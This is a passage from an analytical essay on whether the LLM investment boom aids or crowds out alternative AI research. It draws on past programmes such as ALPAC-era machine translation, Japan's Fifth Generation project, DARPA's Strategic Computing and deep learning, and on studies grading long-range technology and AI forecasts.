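The replies to Chollet so far depend on the boom continuing to fund alternatives to LLMs. If investors lose heavily on LLMs, they may stop funding AI of every kind, as happened in earlier AI winters, when funding fell after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. The boom would then have helped other designs for a few years but left them short of money afterwards.

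There was no sign of such a retreat in November 2026, when Anthropic's shares rose on their first day of trading after its record share sale. But a retreat would now do more damage than it would have a few years ago, because Anthropic must pay about $70 billion for computing within a year, more than twice its revenue for the first nine months of 2026.

Fixed bills like these make exploratory research easy to cut. Suppose a laboratory has $100 of revenue, owes $70 for computing, and spends $20 on its products and $10 on research into other designs. If revenue falls by 10%, the laboratory can cover the whole loss by cancelling the exploratory research, and customers won't notice. The chips would still be there, however, and owners with fewer customers might rent them out cheaply. After a crash, a university group could find it easier to get computing than money for salaries.

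A collapse in LLM investment would also put companies that pursue other designs at risk. Those that had already raised money could continue for a while, and some disappointed LLM investors might switch to them. But Nvidia is one of AMI Labs' backers, and it would have less to invest if LLM companies stopped buying its chips. Investors who had just lost money on LLMs might also be wary of other kinds of AI, such as world models.

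Whether the boom helps or hurts research on other designs depends a good deal on when the crash comes. Suppose this research would receive $100 million a year without the boom, $200 million a year during it, and $50 million a year after a crash. Over ten years, it would receive $1 billion with no boom, $1.25 billion if the crash came after five years, and $800 million if it came after two. In this example, the boom has to last about three years and four months for the research to break even. These totals leave out the damage from interruption. A doctoral student who leaves the field when the money stops may not return when it starts again.

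### The comparison that would settle it

Chollet's claim compares actual history with one in which the LLM boom never happened. The closest available test would compare places that the boom affected to different degrees. A study could take university departments that worked on other designs in 2019 and compare those that later lost many people to LLM companies with similar departments that lost few. For each year since, it would record how many people worked on each design and how much computing they used. Klinger and colleagues propose something similar, which is to follow researchers who move from universities into industry.

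The study would also have to follow people who left, because someone who moved from Meta to AMI Labs hasn't abandoned the search. It would have to measure the total as well as the differences between departments, since the boom may have raised salaries and chip prices for everyone.

Those totals would make it possible to measure crowding out in years of work at the 2019 rate. If the seven years from 2020 to 2026 contained ten years' worth of work on other designs, the search gained three years' work during the boom. If they contained only two years' worth, the search lost five, the low end of Chollet's range. Much of the data would have to come from the large laboratories, which haven't published it.

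## What did earlier research programmes yield when their first approach failed?

Governments have funded large AI programmes before, and some of those programmes used an approach that didn't reach the goal. If the indirect claim describes how research usually works, those programmes should have left behind people, tools or findings that later helped someone succeed with a different approach.

### Machine translation

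In January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer that translated Russian sentences into English using a vocabulary of 250 words and six grammar rules. Over roughly the next decade, the US government spent about $20 million (very roughly $200 million in today's money) trying to produce a system that could translate scientific papers. Researchers usually combined a large dictionary with handwritten grammar rules.

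By 1964 the government agencies funding machine translation were worried about the lack of progress and set up a committee of scientists to investigate, Hutchins (2014) writes. ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) found that after eight years Georgetown still needed people to correct the computer's output, and that the corrected version took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human translation. People reading uncorrected translations of physics papers were 21% slower than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. In an article on space biology, one system translated "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The samples from the 1954 demonstration were easier to read than the output of ten years later because they used simple, selected sentences.

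ALPAC saw no "immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation, but it thought the money had helped linguists learn about language. Most linguists had believed that ordinary sentences usually have only one grammatical structure. When researchers programmed computers to list every structure that a reasonable grammar allowed, many sentences turned out to have several. ALPAC's chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. That was more than the government had spent on machine translation in an average year.

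A letter printed with the report mentions a fear that readers would take the report as a reason to stop funding computational linguistics too. Funding did largely stop for machine translation, at least. Nelson (1967) found only a small number of American institutions still working on it. Hutchins (1996) says that substantial American funding stopped for about twenty years, while Hutchins's shorter history, *Machine Translation*, says that most research funding stopped for a decade.

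The original approach eventually led to a product. Systran, developed by a former member of the Georgetown project, began translating Russian for the US Air Force in 1970, for readers who could tolerate rough translations. But the methods behind today's much better translations came from speech recognition. Around 1990, researchers at IBM applied statistical techniques from that field to the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which Canada had paid to have translated so that its citizens could read them in both English and French. The computer estimated from the paired texts which words corresponded.

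The researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 also tested it mainly on translation. Machine translation research therefore helped produce the design behind today's LLMs, but this came half a century after ALPAC and made little use of the hand-written rules that the first $20 million paid for.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started a ten-year project to build a new kind of computer. The announcement promised a machine that could think, talk and respond to voice commands, according to the Los Angeles Times article *‘Fifth-Generation Computer’ Makes U.S. Debut* (1989). The technical target was narrower, a prototype with a thousand processors that would make between 100 million and a billion logical inferences a second (Kahaner, *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary*, 1993). The project relied on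 logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them.

The project lasted eleven years and cost about 54 billion yen, or $417 million by the conversion in Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993). Seven years in, its leaders acknowledged that they had not made the advances in AI they had expected, and said their main goal was now parallel processing, in which many processors work on a problem at once. The largest machine then had 64 processors. By the end, the project had built one with 512, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum.

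The hardware may have barely reached its speed target. Kahaner gives a forecast that implies each processor made about 200,000 inferences a second. If coordinating the processors had added no overhead, 512 of them would have made about 100 million inferences a second, the bottom of the planned range.

But by then ordinary computers had caught up. Uchida (1994), in *General Report of the FGCS Folow-on Project*, reports that the project's programming language ran at 3.7 million inferences a second on a commercial DEC machine. That is roughly eighteen times the speed of one of the project's own processors. A committee that MITI organised to assess the results rated them highly as academic work but thought they were too far from the market's needs for companies to sell within a few years.

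Shapiro (1992), who attended an evaluation workshop at the end of the FGCS project, heard nearly every speaker praise the software. Some said that investing so much in hardware had been a mistake, and all seemed to agree that the software had less impact because it ran only on the project's own machines. Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, put the project's economic impact so far at "probably close to zero" but thought it might become enormous. It is hard to see such an impact in today's AI systems, which learn from data and don't run on logic programming.

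The project did more for people's careers. A June 1992 New York Times story, reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, credits it with training hundreds or perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science. About 30 of its researchers moved to major universities. But the number of company staff working on it fell from 500 to 50 in two years, and nobody seems to have tracked what most of them did next.

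The Fifth Generation project is a warning to anyone who thinks the answer to the LLM boom is to fund an alternative. MITI generously funded a departure from the standard design of computers, but it chose one successor design and largely stuck with it for a decade. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* argues that nobody can plan ten years of basic research tightly in advance, with fixed phases and milestones.

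### Strategic Computing and the self-driving car

The United States responded with its own programme, run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) promised machine intelligence with "unprecedented capabilities" and three military applications: a self-driving vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots, and a system to help commanders manage a naval battle. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management* explains that DARPA wanted applications that would intrigue the military services. DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Computer technology* describes the programme as a ten-year, billion-dollar initiative.

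Most of the money was for things that other projects could use. Of the $295 million that DARPA budgeted for the first three years, $48 million was for the three applications. Another $159 million was for the underlying technology, such as chips, computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules collected from specialists). The budget also included $79 million for infrastructure, including networks and a service that made chips from researchers' designs.

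The self-driving vehicle prototype cost $900,000. Time reported that it confused shadows and logs, wobbled as it approached gates and got mixed up at intersections. The Pentagon hoped for a model that could manage complex manoeuvres at 25 miles an hour by the 1990s. DARPA ended the project around the end of the 1980s without a vehicle that the army could use.

The programme also helped fund research at Carnegie Mellon University, where Dean Pomerleau built ALVINN in the late 1980s, a small neural network that computed a steering direction from a coarse camera image of the road. In 1995, a later Carnegie Mellon vehicle with different software steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States.

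DARPA then offered prizes for races between driverless vehicles. No vehicle finished the first one, in 2004, and the best covered about seven miles. Five finished a 132-mile course the following year, and a car from Stanford was the fastest. Google recruited people from the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for the project that became Waymo.

A plausible path leads from Strategic Computing to the cars that now carry paying passengers, but it took more than thirty years and a lot of money from other sources. It was not the only path. In 1987, a van built in Germany by Ernst Dickmanns's group drove itself at 96 kilometres an hour on an empty motorway. Strategic Computing probably made self-driving cars arrive sooner, but it is hard to say how much sooner, because Dickmanns's group was ahead of it in road driving.

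Roland and Shiman (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, found that even veterans of the Strategic Computing programme disagreed about its goals and achievements. DARPA had commissioned their history but later withdrew its support, because a favourable account would look like a whitewash and the agency's enemies could use a critical one against it. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of the book, calls the programme's results mixed and suggests that many of its goals may have been premature.

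Another reviewer, Bowen, wonders in *Billion-buck voyage into unknown* what might have happened if DARPA had spent the money on networking, since Tim Berners-Lee developed the World Wide Web at about the same time with almost no financial support. But Berners-Lee needed so little money partly because the internet already existed, and DARPA had paid for much of its early development.

### When the money stopped

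These disappointments were part of two broader AI winters. Machine translation lost funding first, after ALPAC's report. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical review of AI for Britain's Science Research Council, and most British AI research lost its support. DARPA also cut its AI funding in the mid-1970s, including for speech recognition.

The second winter began in 1987 and affected companies as well as government programmes. Several firms sold Lisp machines, expensive computers that ran the favourite programming language of American AI researchers. The market for these machines collapsed when cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. Many businesses had also found that expert systems were costly to keep up to date. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's main computing office that November, made deep cuts to AI funding.

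Some of what Strategic Computing funded was easier to keep going than the rest after expert systems went out of fashion. Researchers could still send designs to the shared chip-making service, but a company that had spent years writing rules for one expert system had rules that no one else needed.

### Tracing deep learning backwards

Deep learning is the obvious example of an unfashionable approach that eventually succeeded. Its breakthrough came in an annual contest in which programs classified photographs into 1,000 categories. Each program had five guesses per photograph, and was marked wrong if none was correct. The winner's error rate was 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network, now called AlexNet, that had an error rate of 15.3%. The next best team's error rate was 26.2%.

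The 15.3% came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had extra training images. A single network scored 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

AlexNet needed people who knew how to train a neural network like it, fast enough chips, and over a million labelled photographs. Different people had paid for each, and most of the money was spent for purposes unrelated to AI.

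Funding for unfashionable research mattered mainly because it supported the people doing it. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), which supports groups of researchers at different universities, helped bring Hinton to Toronto in 1987. He had been working in the United States and disliked how much of its AI funding came from the military. In 2004, when few computer scientists took neural networks seriously, CIFAR set up a programme under Hinton that also included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Its budget was reportedly well under a million dollars a year, enough for regular meetings and some support for researchers and students.

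Two years later, Hinton and his colleagues published a method for training deep networks one layer at a time, and interest in the field began to recover. AlexNet didn't use that method. CIFAR's money helped mainly by keeping together a community where students such as Krizhevsky and Sutskever could learn the subject. LeCun had developed the network's basic layout even earlier at Bell Labs, AT&T's research laboratory, to read handwritten digits.

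The chips were the graphics processors in Hooker's history, and gamers had paid for them. In 2007, Nvidia released software that made its graphics cards much easier to use for work other than graphics. Krizhevsky later trained the network for five to six days on two Nvidia cards, which sold for about $500 each.

Fei-Fei Li and her colleagues collected millions of photographs from the web for a database called ImageNet. They paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check what each one showed. The project needed research money, but it would have been hopeless if people hadn't already put billions of pictures online for their own reasons.

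This history supports part of the indirect claim, because large spending on something else made a new design practical. The small sums also mattered, because cheap graphics cards were useful for neural networks only if someone still wanted to train them. CIFAR may not have been indispensable, though, since a Swiss group outside its programme was also training deep networks on graphics chips and won several image-recognition contests in 2011. Without AlexNet, the breakthrough would probably have come a little later from someone else.

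### Two programmes outside AI

In 1976, the US Energy Research and Development Administration published a plan for a fusion power plant, which would confine hot gas with magnets and release energy by fusing hydrogen nuclei. The plan's date for a demonstration plant depended explicitly on funding. It was 1990 with the most money researchers could use effectively, and 1993, 1998 or 2005 with progressively smaller budgets. If funding stayed roughly flat, a plant might never be built.

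In 1980 Congress passed a law that set a target of about 2000 for fusion, but it didn't provide the money. Funding fell during the 1980s and, after inflation, eventually dropped below the plan's lowest level. No fusion plant supplies electricity to a grid today, but the government never met the forecast's conditions, so this doesn't show that the forecast was wrong.

It doesn't show that the forecast was right, either. In the early 1980s, researchers found that the hot gas lost heat faster when they heated it more strongly. The planners had not known this. A German group soon found conditions that reduced the problem, but more money in 1976 could not have guaranteed that discovery. The magnetic approach has since produced better experiments and many trained people, but no power plant.

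In December 2022, a different approach became the first to release more fusion energy than was delivered to the target. The US National Ignition Facility fired lasers at a small capsule of fuel and got about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. The lasers drew far more energy than that from the grid, so this was a long way from a power plant. The United States had built the facility mainly to help maintain its nuclear weapons without testing them, so energy researchers benefited from money spent for another purpose, as with graphics chips.

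The Human Genome Project started with methods that were too expensive to finish the job. It began in 1990 with a plan to read the roughly three billion bases, or chemical letters, of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Reading one base then cost $2 to $5, so the sequencing alone would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion. The planners aimed to cut the price to 50 cents a base. Researchers spent the early years making maps, reading the smaller genomes of organisms such as yeast, and improving the machines, and left most of the human sequencing until the late 1990s.

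The Human Genome Project finished in 2003, two years early, for about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. Its sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches, which other researchers completed in 2022 with newer methods.

The Human Genome Project is a better model for the direct claim than for the indirect one. Scientists already knew in 1990 that their basic method could read DNA and roughly how much DNA there was to read, so the main problem was cost. Someone who thinks today's AI designs need only cheaper computing and steady refinement can reasonably cite the project. The early translation systems are more relevant to anyone who thinks LLMs lack an essential ability, because cheaper computers alone would not have made those systems good.

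### What these cases can support

| Programme | Promise | Money | Result | Help to later success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US machine translation, to 1966 | Useful automatic translation of scientific papers | About $20 million | Output still needed human correction | Advances in linguistics and one lasting product, but little of the method that later worked |
| Fifth Generation, 1982–1992 | A parallel computer that reasoned with logic | About 54 billion yen | Machines worked but had no market | Trained engineers, with little visible influence on today's AI |
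| Strategic Computing, 1983–1993 | Machine intelligence for three military uses | About $1 billion | No usable military vehicle from the original project | Shared tools, and early research on self-driving cars |
| Deep learning, to 2012 | No single programme or promise | Small research grants, plus large spending on games and the web | Image-recognition error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next team | Led to today's AI systems |
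| US magnetic fusion, from 1976 | A demonstration plant, by a date that depended on funding | Less than the plan's dated options required | No power plant | Better experiments and trained people; final value unknown |
| Human Genome Project, 1990–2003 | The human DNA sequence in 15 years | About $2.7 billion (1991 dollars) | Essentially met its goal, early | Cheaper sequencing and data that biologists still use |

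All six cases are famous, which makes them a poor sample. The three AI programmes were chosen because each had a stated goal, a chosen approach and a public assessment when it ended. Deep learning was chosen because it succeeded, and tracing a success backwards shows only the spending that helped. For every small group like Hinton's, there may have been dozens with similar grants and a wrong idea whose histories no one has written. Fusion and the genome are useful contrasts, but someone else could have chosen supersonic airliners and the Moon landings instead.

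We could learn very little from a sample of three programmes, even a fair one, about how often failed programmes help. If we count machine translation and Strategic Computing as having contributed to a later success, but not the Fifth Generation, the rate is two out of three, and the usual 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 9% to 99%. If we count only programmes that themselves found the approach that later worked, the rate is arguably zero out of three, which is still compatible with an underlying rate as high as 71%.

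The cases are more useful for showing which kinds of spending tend to keep their value. Graphics chips, a chip-making service and trained researchers all found new uses, whereas hand-written translation rules and computers built for one programming language mostly didn't. Today's AI data centres look more like graphics chips, provided that the next design can run on them. The failed programmes also took a long time to produce useful results, so anyone who relies on them as precedents for the indirect claim should expect a delay of decades, unless there is a reason to expect faster progress now.

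Scale might be such a reason. Strategic Computing's billion dollars would be worth $2 billion to $3 billion today. Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI capital expenditure for 2026 works out to about that much every day. Research budgets are a fairer comparison, but OpenAI spent an estimated $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 alone, which is also more than Strategic Computing spent in ten years. None of the earlier AI programmes came close to this size, so their record doesn't show whether a hundred times as much money leaves behind a hundred times as many useful things, or only a few more.

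The other difference is that AI companies now have customers. MITI or DARPA could end a programme with one decision, and a single committee's report did lasting damage to machine translation. Anthropic's revenue was about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, and many of Claude's customers would presumably keep paying if a committee announced that LLMs would never become AGI. That gives the research a source of money that machine translation lacked in 1966. But the makers of Lisp machines had customers too, and lost them within a few years once cheaper computers could do the same job.

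## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

The Fifth Generation project and Strategic Computing both fell short of their planners' forecasts. Researchers have also graded much larger collections of forecasts after their target dates passed, and found success rates from below 10% to about 76%. Much of that spread comes from which forecasts they chose and what they counted as a success.

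### A hundred predictions for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, published *The Year 2000*, a founding text of professional futurology. It lists 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What?". He counted a prediction as accurate if its average rating was at least "Okay", the second-highest rating. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% passed.

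Accuracy varied widely by field. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that about 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright's panel gave some of its best ratings to predictions of satellite broadcasts to homes and the widespread use of computers in business, and some of its worst to predictions of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

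Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90–95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser doubts they meant only that most of the innovations had a good chance, because they described a second list of "less likely" innovations as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83%, so they must have thought the first hundred were likelier than that. On this reading, they expected at least 90 successes and got about 45, so they were severely overconfident. Whether 45 is a good score is a separate question, and it is hard to answer because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same list.

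### Whether it happened, and whether it happened on time

Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published Davidson's report, commissioned a larger study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). The study took 769 forecasts, all for at least ten years ahead, from 16 documents on technology, population, the economy and other subjects. Mullins could establish the outcomes of 435, and counted a forecast as successful if the event occurred within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, an event forecast in 1990 for 2000 had to occur between 1997 and 2003.

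About 35% of the forecasts succeeded, as did 37% of those about technology. The rate was 34% for ten-year forecasts, 33% for those looking 11 to 20 years ahead, and 36% for longer ones. The 30% rule gives a ten-year forecast a window of six years and a thirty-year forecast a window of eighteen, so the similar rates don't mean that an event thirty years away is as easy to date as one ten years away.

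An earlier study by the same company, which Fye and colleagues published in 2013, applied the 30% rule to technology forecasts only. Kott and Perconti report that it found success rates of 38–39% up to ten years ahead and only 14% beyond that. It left out forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers. The two studies' results differ on whether accuracy falls over longer time horizons. Slow-moving subjects such as population can't explain the difference, since Mullins's technology forecasts did slightly better than average. The choice of documents might explain it, since Open Philanthropy picked Mullins's partly for their analytical rigour.

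In a rough breakdown of Mullins's figures, forecasts usually failed because the event hadn't happened, rather than because it happened in the wrong year. Of the 423 forecasts left after excluding 12 outliers, 152 came true within the window and another 84 came true at some other time. The remaining 187, or 44%, had not come true at all as far as Mullins could tell, including numerical forecasts that turned out wrong.

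Mullins also found that forecasts were about as likely to be too early as too late. But a forecast has a measurable timing error only if the event has occurred. If some of the other 187 events eventually happen, nearly all will come later than forecast, so the finding doesn't rule out optimism among forecasters.

### Weapons that passed their tests

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable result using a different standard. They collected 81 predictions of what military technology would be like in 2020 from five 1990s sources, one of them an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the predictions in their own fields on a scale from 0 to 1, with partial credit allowed.

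A prediction counted as entirely true if anyone in a technologically developed country had built the system and had qualified it through tests and demonstrations, offered it for sale, or put it into even experimental use. Kott and Perconti did not require adoption by an army because, they argue, armies often buy new weapons only when a war requires them, which has little to do with whether the technology works. They also discarded predictions too vague to assess. Both choices are reasonable, but they tend to raise the accuracy score.

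Kott and Perconti call the overall accuracy of the military forecasts they studied "quite high". Karnofsky's *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* gives rates of 76% and 37% for two studies, one of which is Kott and Perconti's, so the 76% is almost certainly theirs. Under Mullins's rule, a prediction for 2020 could also fail by coming true too early, whereas Kott and Perconti accepted any earlier date.

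### Three novelists and a list of futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how well thoughtful people predict the future when they haven't been selected for being right. He asked Arb Research, a small research firm, to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. Arb excluded their fiction and searched about a third of their nonfiction. It scored each prediction's difficulty from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for something prescient with no trend to support it. The table covers predictions at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb assigned them the average horizon of the same author's dated predictions.

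| Author | Right / wrong / ambiguous or near miss | Success rate without ambiguous cases | Success rate if ambiguous cases count as wrong | Success rate on difficult predictions (4 or 5), without ambiguous cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 / 29 / 14 | 44% | 35% | 48% |
| Clarke | 129 / 148 / 48 | 47% | 40% | 58% |
| Heinlein | 19 / 41 / 7 | 32% | 28% | 6% |

Karnofsky calls Asimov's predictions impressive, Clarke's fairly solid and Heinlein's bad, and the group's record as a whole "fine". He admits that he has no clear benchmark for "fine" and that he simply read the predictions and judged how surprising they would have been. In 1964, for instance, Asimov predicted that people in 2014 would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books.

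A much harsher review started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. It found that 4 of 59 predictions by the inventor Ray Kurzweil were correct, or 7%, although his supporters claim 86%. The physicist Michio Kaku was right 3% of the time and the business writer Patrick Dixon 10%. Several others had made predictions too vague to grade.

Differences between the two samples explain part of the gap. Novelists who wrote essays on the side may be more careful than people who became known for sweeping visions of the future, and several people on the Wikipedia list applied one idea, such as accelerating exponential growth, to nearly everything. Neither sample is random. A commenter on Karnofsky's essay suspected that science fiction writers whose ideas aged badly wouldn't still be famous. If so, the Big Three's record would make science fiction writers in general look more accurate than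 they were.

The graders also treated imprecise statements differently. Karnofsky's percentages leave out near misses, while the harsher review counted them as wrong and did not grade claims that something "may" happen. As the table shows, counting every ambiguous case as wrong lowers the novelists' scores by only 4 to 9 percentage points. Most of the gap must therefore come from the samples or from more lenient standards for "right".

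Those standards differed partly in how they treated obvious predictions. The harsher reviewer gave no credit for predicting that a trend already under way would grow somewhat, and objected that Arb had marked several such statements as correct. Most of Kurzweil's few correct predictions were safe, such as his 1999 prediction that cochlear implants, which were already spreading, would be in wide use by 2019. Karnofsky addressed this problem by reporting difficult predictions separately, which makes Heinlein look far worse and the other two slightly better.

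Even a single set of ratings can support different verdicts. Volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). About 12% of the individual ratings were "true", but only three predictions had an average that rounded to 1. The average is a harsh measure, though. If seven of ten people rate a prediction true (1) and three rate it weakly false (4), the average is 1.9, which rounds to 2, or "weakly true".

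### The same prediction, right and wrong

In 1949 Heinlein predicted that by 2000 all aircraft would be controlled by "a giant radar net", run across the continent by a "multiple electronic 'brain'".

A generous grader could call Heinlein's prediction right. Radar covers most busy airspace, computers combine the signals and warn of conflicts, and autopilots fly much of a typical journey. He wrote when computers filled rooms and few people expected them to have anything to do with aeroplanes. He got the direction right, and it seems nobody could have known the details.

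A strict grader would take "all" and "controlled" literally and mark the prediction wrong, because human controllers still direct air traffic and human pilots still land most airliners. Heinlein's 1980 remark that a totally automated system "ought to be built" supports this reading.

Arb initially graded the prediction correct. When a reader objected in the comments on the LessWrong version of Karnofsky's essay, Arb's data collector agreed and changed the grade to "ambiguous". The reader still thought it was a complete miss. One such change would move Heinlein's overall rate by less than two percentage points, but a consistently generous or strict grader makes the same choice dozens of times.

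### Trends compared with experts

Mullins sorted the forecasts by how their authors had made them. The five methods with more than ten forecasts were:

| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating numerical trends | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Extrapolating trends without numbers | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Mathematical models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

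Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts based on numerical data were the most accurate. Mullins cites two older findings consistent with this. Accuracy fell when experts adjusted numerical forecasts, and experts' joint judgements were less accurate than the average of their separate answers.

The size of the gap is less certain than the table suggests. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one report, which the research organisation RAND published in 1964, so the bottom row mostly measures that report's accuracy. The numerical trend forecasts varied widely in accuracy. A NASA study of space got 68% right, a United Nations projection of urban population 43%, and a UN forecast about agriculture 20%. The comparison also didn't test each method on the same questions, as it should have.

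Mullins concludes that every method beat a random guess, but the statistical test used could not show this. The test's starting assumption was that each method was at least as good as guessing, and only strong evidence would lead to its rejection. A random guess would have succeeded 21% of the time. Experts succeeded 17% of the time after outliers were excluded, which is worse than guessing, but not by enough to reject the assumption.

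The random-guessing baseline is also doubtful. It assumes that every event will happen within a 59-year span, but only 56% of these events had happened. If a random date has a 21% chance of being right for an event that occurs, the chance across all events is only about 12%. On that figure, the experts do better than guessing, whereas Fye and colleagues had concluded that long-term forecasts did worse. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, finds neither study's version of random guessing convincing.

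The best case for extrapolation comes from the cost of technologies that companies already make. Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip, but in its general form it means that cost falls by the same percentage, r, every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × (1 − r)ᵗ

Wright's law, named after an aircraft engineer who described it in 1936, means that cost falls by the same percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles:

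cost of the next unit = cost of the first unit × (units made so far)⁻ʷ

If w is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by about 20%. If cumulative production doubles every two years, Wright's law predicts that the cost will fall by about 10.6% a year, the same as Moore's law with r set to 10.6%. If production slows so that doubling takes four years, Wright's law predicts a fall of only 5.4% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 10.6%.

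In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested both laws on historical data for 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to a technology's early years, then compared its predictions of later costs with the actual costs. Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's. Production of most of these technologies had grown roughly exponentially, and under exponential growth the two laws' predictions are nearly the same.

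Because Wright's law and Moore's law forecast costs about equally well, they are weak evidence that spending speeds up progress. If Wright's law describes a cause, companies can lower costs sooner by making more, but if Moore's law does, costs fall over time regardless of how much companies make. Lower costs could also cause higher production, because people buy more of a product as it gets cheaper. The data may make both laws look more accurate than they are, since a technology that companies abandoned early is unlikely to have a long price history.

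Extrapolation also goes wrong when the forecaster picks the wrong numbers. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and that the annual gain would exceed one year within a decade. The actual gain in the United States was about 0.2 years annually. Dixon was right in 1998 that phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have many of them by 2005. People instead bought mobile phones, which had also become cheaper.

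### Goals that nobody has reached

These laws predict the prices of products that are already for sale, and AGI has no past prices to extrapolate. Forecasters can extrapolate the cost of computing instead, but to predict AGI from it they need a separate argument about how much computing AGI requires. The record of cost forecasts can't support that argument.

Many of the successful predictions also concerned things that already existed. In 1967 engineers already had lasers, communications satellites and business computers, and Kahn and Wiener had to predict how far they would spread. Human hibernation, one of their failed predictions, had never worked and still doesn't. Their list isn't a clean test of whether existing technologies are easier to forecast, because their prediction about excavating with nuclear explosives also failed, and engineers had already tried that. But a success rate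 that mixes the spread of working technologies with the invention of new ones is weak evidence of how well people can predict inventions.

Arb's difficulty scores come closest to separating them. Karnofsky's strictest category contains only difficult predictions about what technology could do by a definite date. The three writers made 25 of these, of which 11 were right, 7 wrong and 7 ambiguous. The sample is small, and even a correct prediction needn't involve an invention. For example, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014.

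A better study would collect predictions of first-time achievements, each precise enough to grade and given with a probability. It would compare them with predictions sceptics made on the same dates. Muehlhauser looked for long-range studies that met most of these conditions and found none. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities and often had little reason to care whether anyone would check their work.

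Goals that no one has achieved before are especially hard to describe precisely. The 1964 RAND report predicted that automation would progress to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would count, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, the prediction had come true by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion; otherwise, it was wrong.

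## How accurate have predictions about AI been?

Some early predictions about AI were more precise than RAND's. In a 1957 talk, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, said that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. The music prediction is harder to grade because Simon didn't say which critics.

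Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original sources of old AI forecasts and concluded that people commonly exaggerate the hype in some of the best-known ones. In 1960, for example, Simon claimed that machines would be capable, "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant human-level AI, because Simon wrote in the same passage that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face.

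Even if machines can do every job, people can keep a comparative advantage in the jobs where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon distinguished what machines could do "technologically" from what people would do "economically". His technological claim was wrong in 1980 and is still wrong for a lot of physical work. His economic claim has been much more accurate, because people still do most of the jobs he listed.

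Marvin Minsky, another founder, said in 1961 that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. They had not done so when he died in 2016, but the word "may" makes the claim almost impossible to refute. In 1967 he wrote that "within a generation" the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, that prediction failed in the 1990s.

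Minsky's most notorious prediction probably shouldn't count against him. In 1970, Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. He denied saying it, and the same reporter called Alan Turing "Ronald" and greatly exaggerated what a Stanford robot could do. Minsky later endorsed a colleague's estimate of four to 400 years, but the earliest record of this that Muehlhauser found is from 1981.

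The mathematician I. J. Good changed his forecast for advanced AI several times. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, within a factor of 1.5, or between 1972 and 1989. In 1962 he predicted an explosion of machine-led science in 1978, and in 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" in about 1994, give or take ten years. The milestones differ slightly, but his central guess was always 16 to 24 years ahead.

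### What the early critics got right

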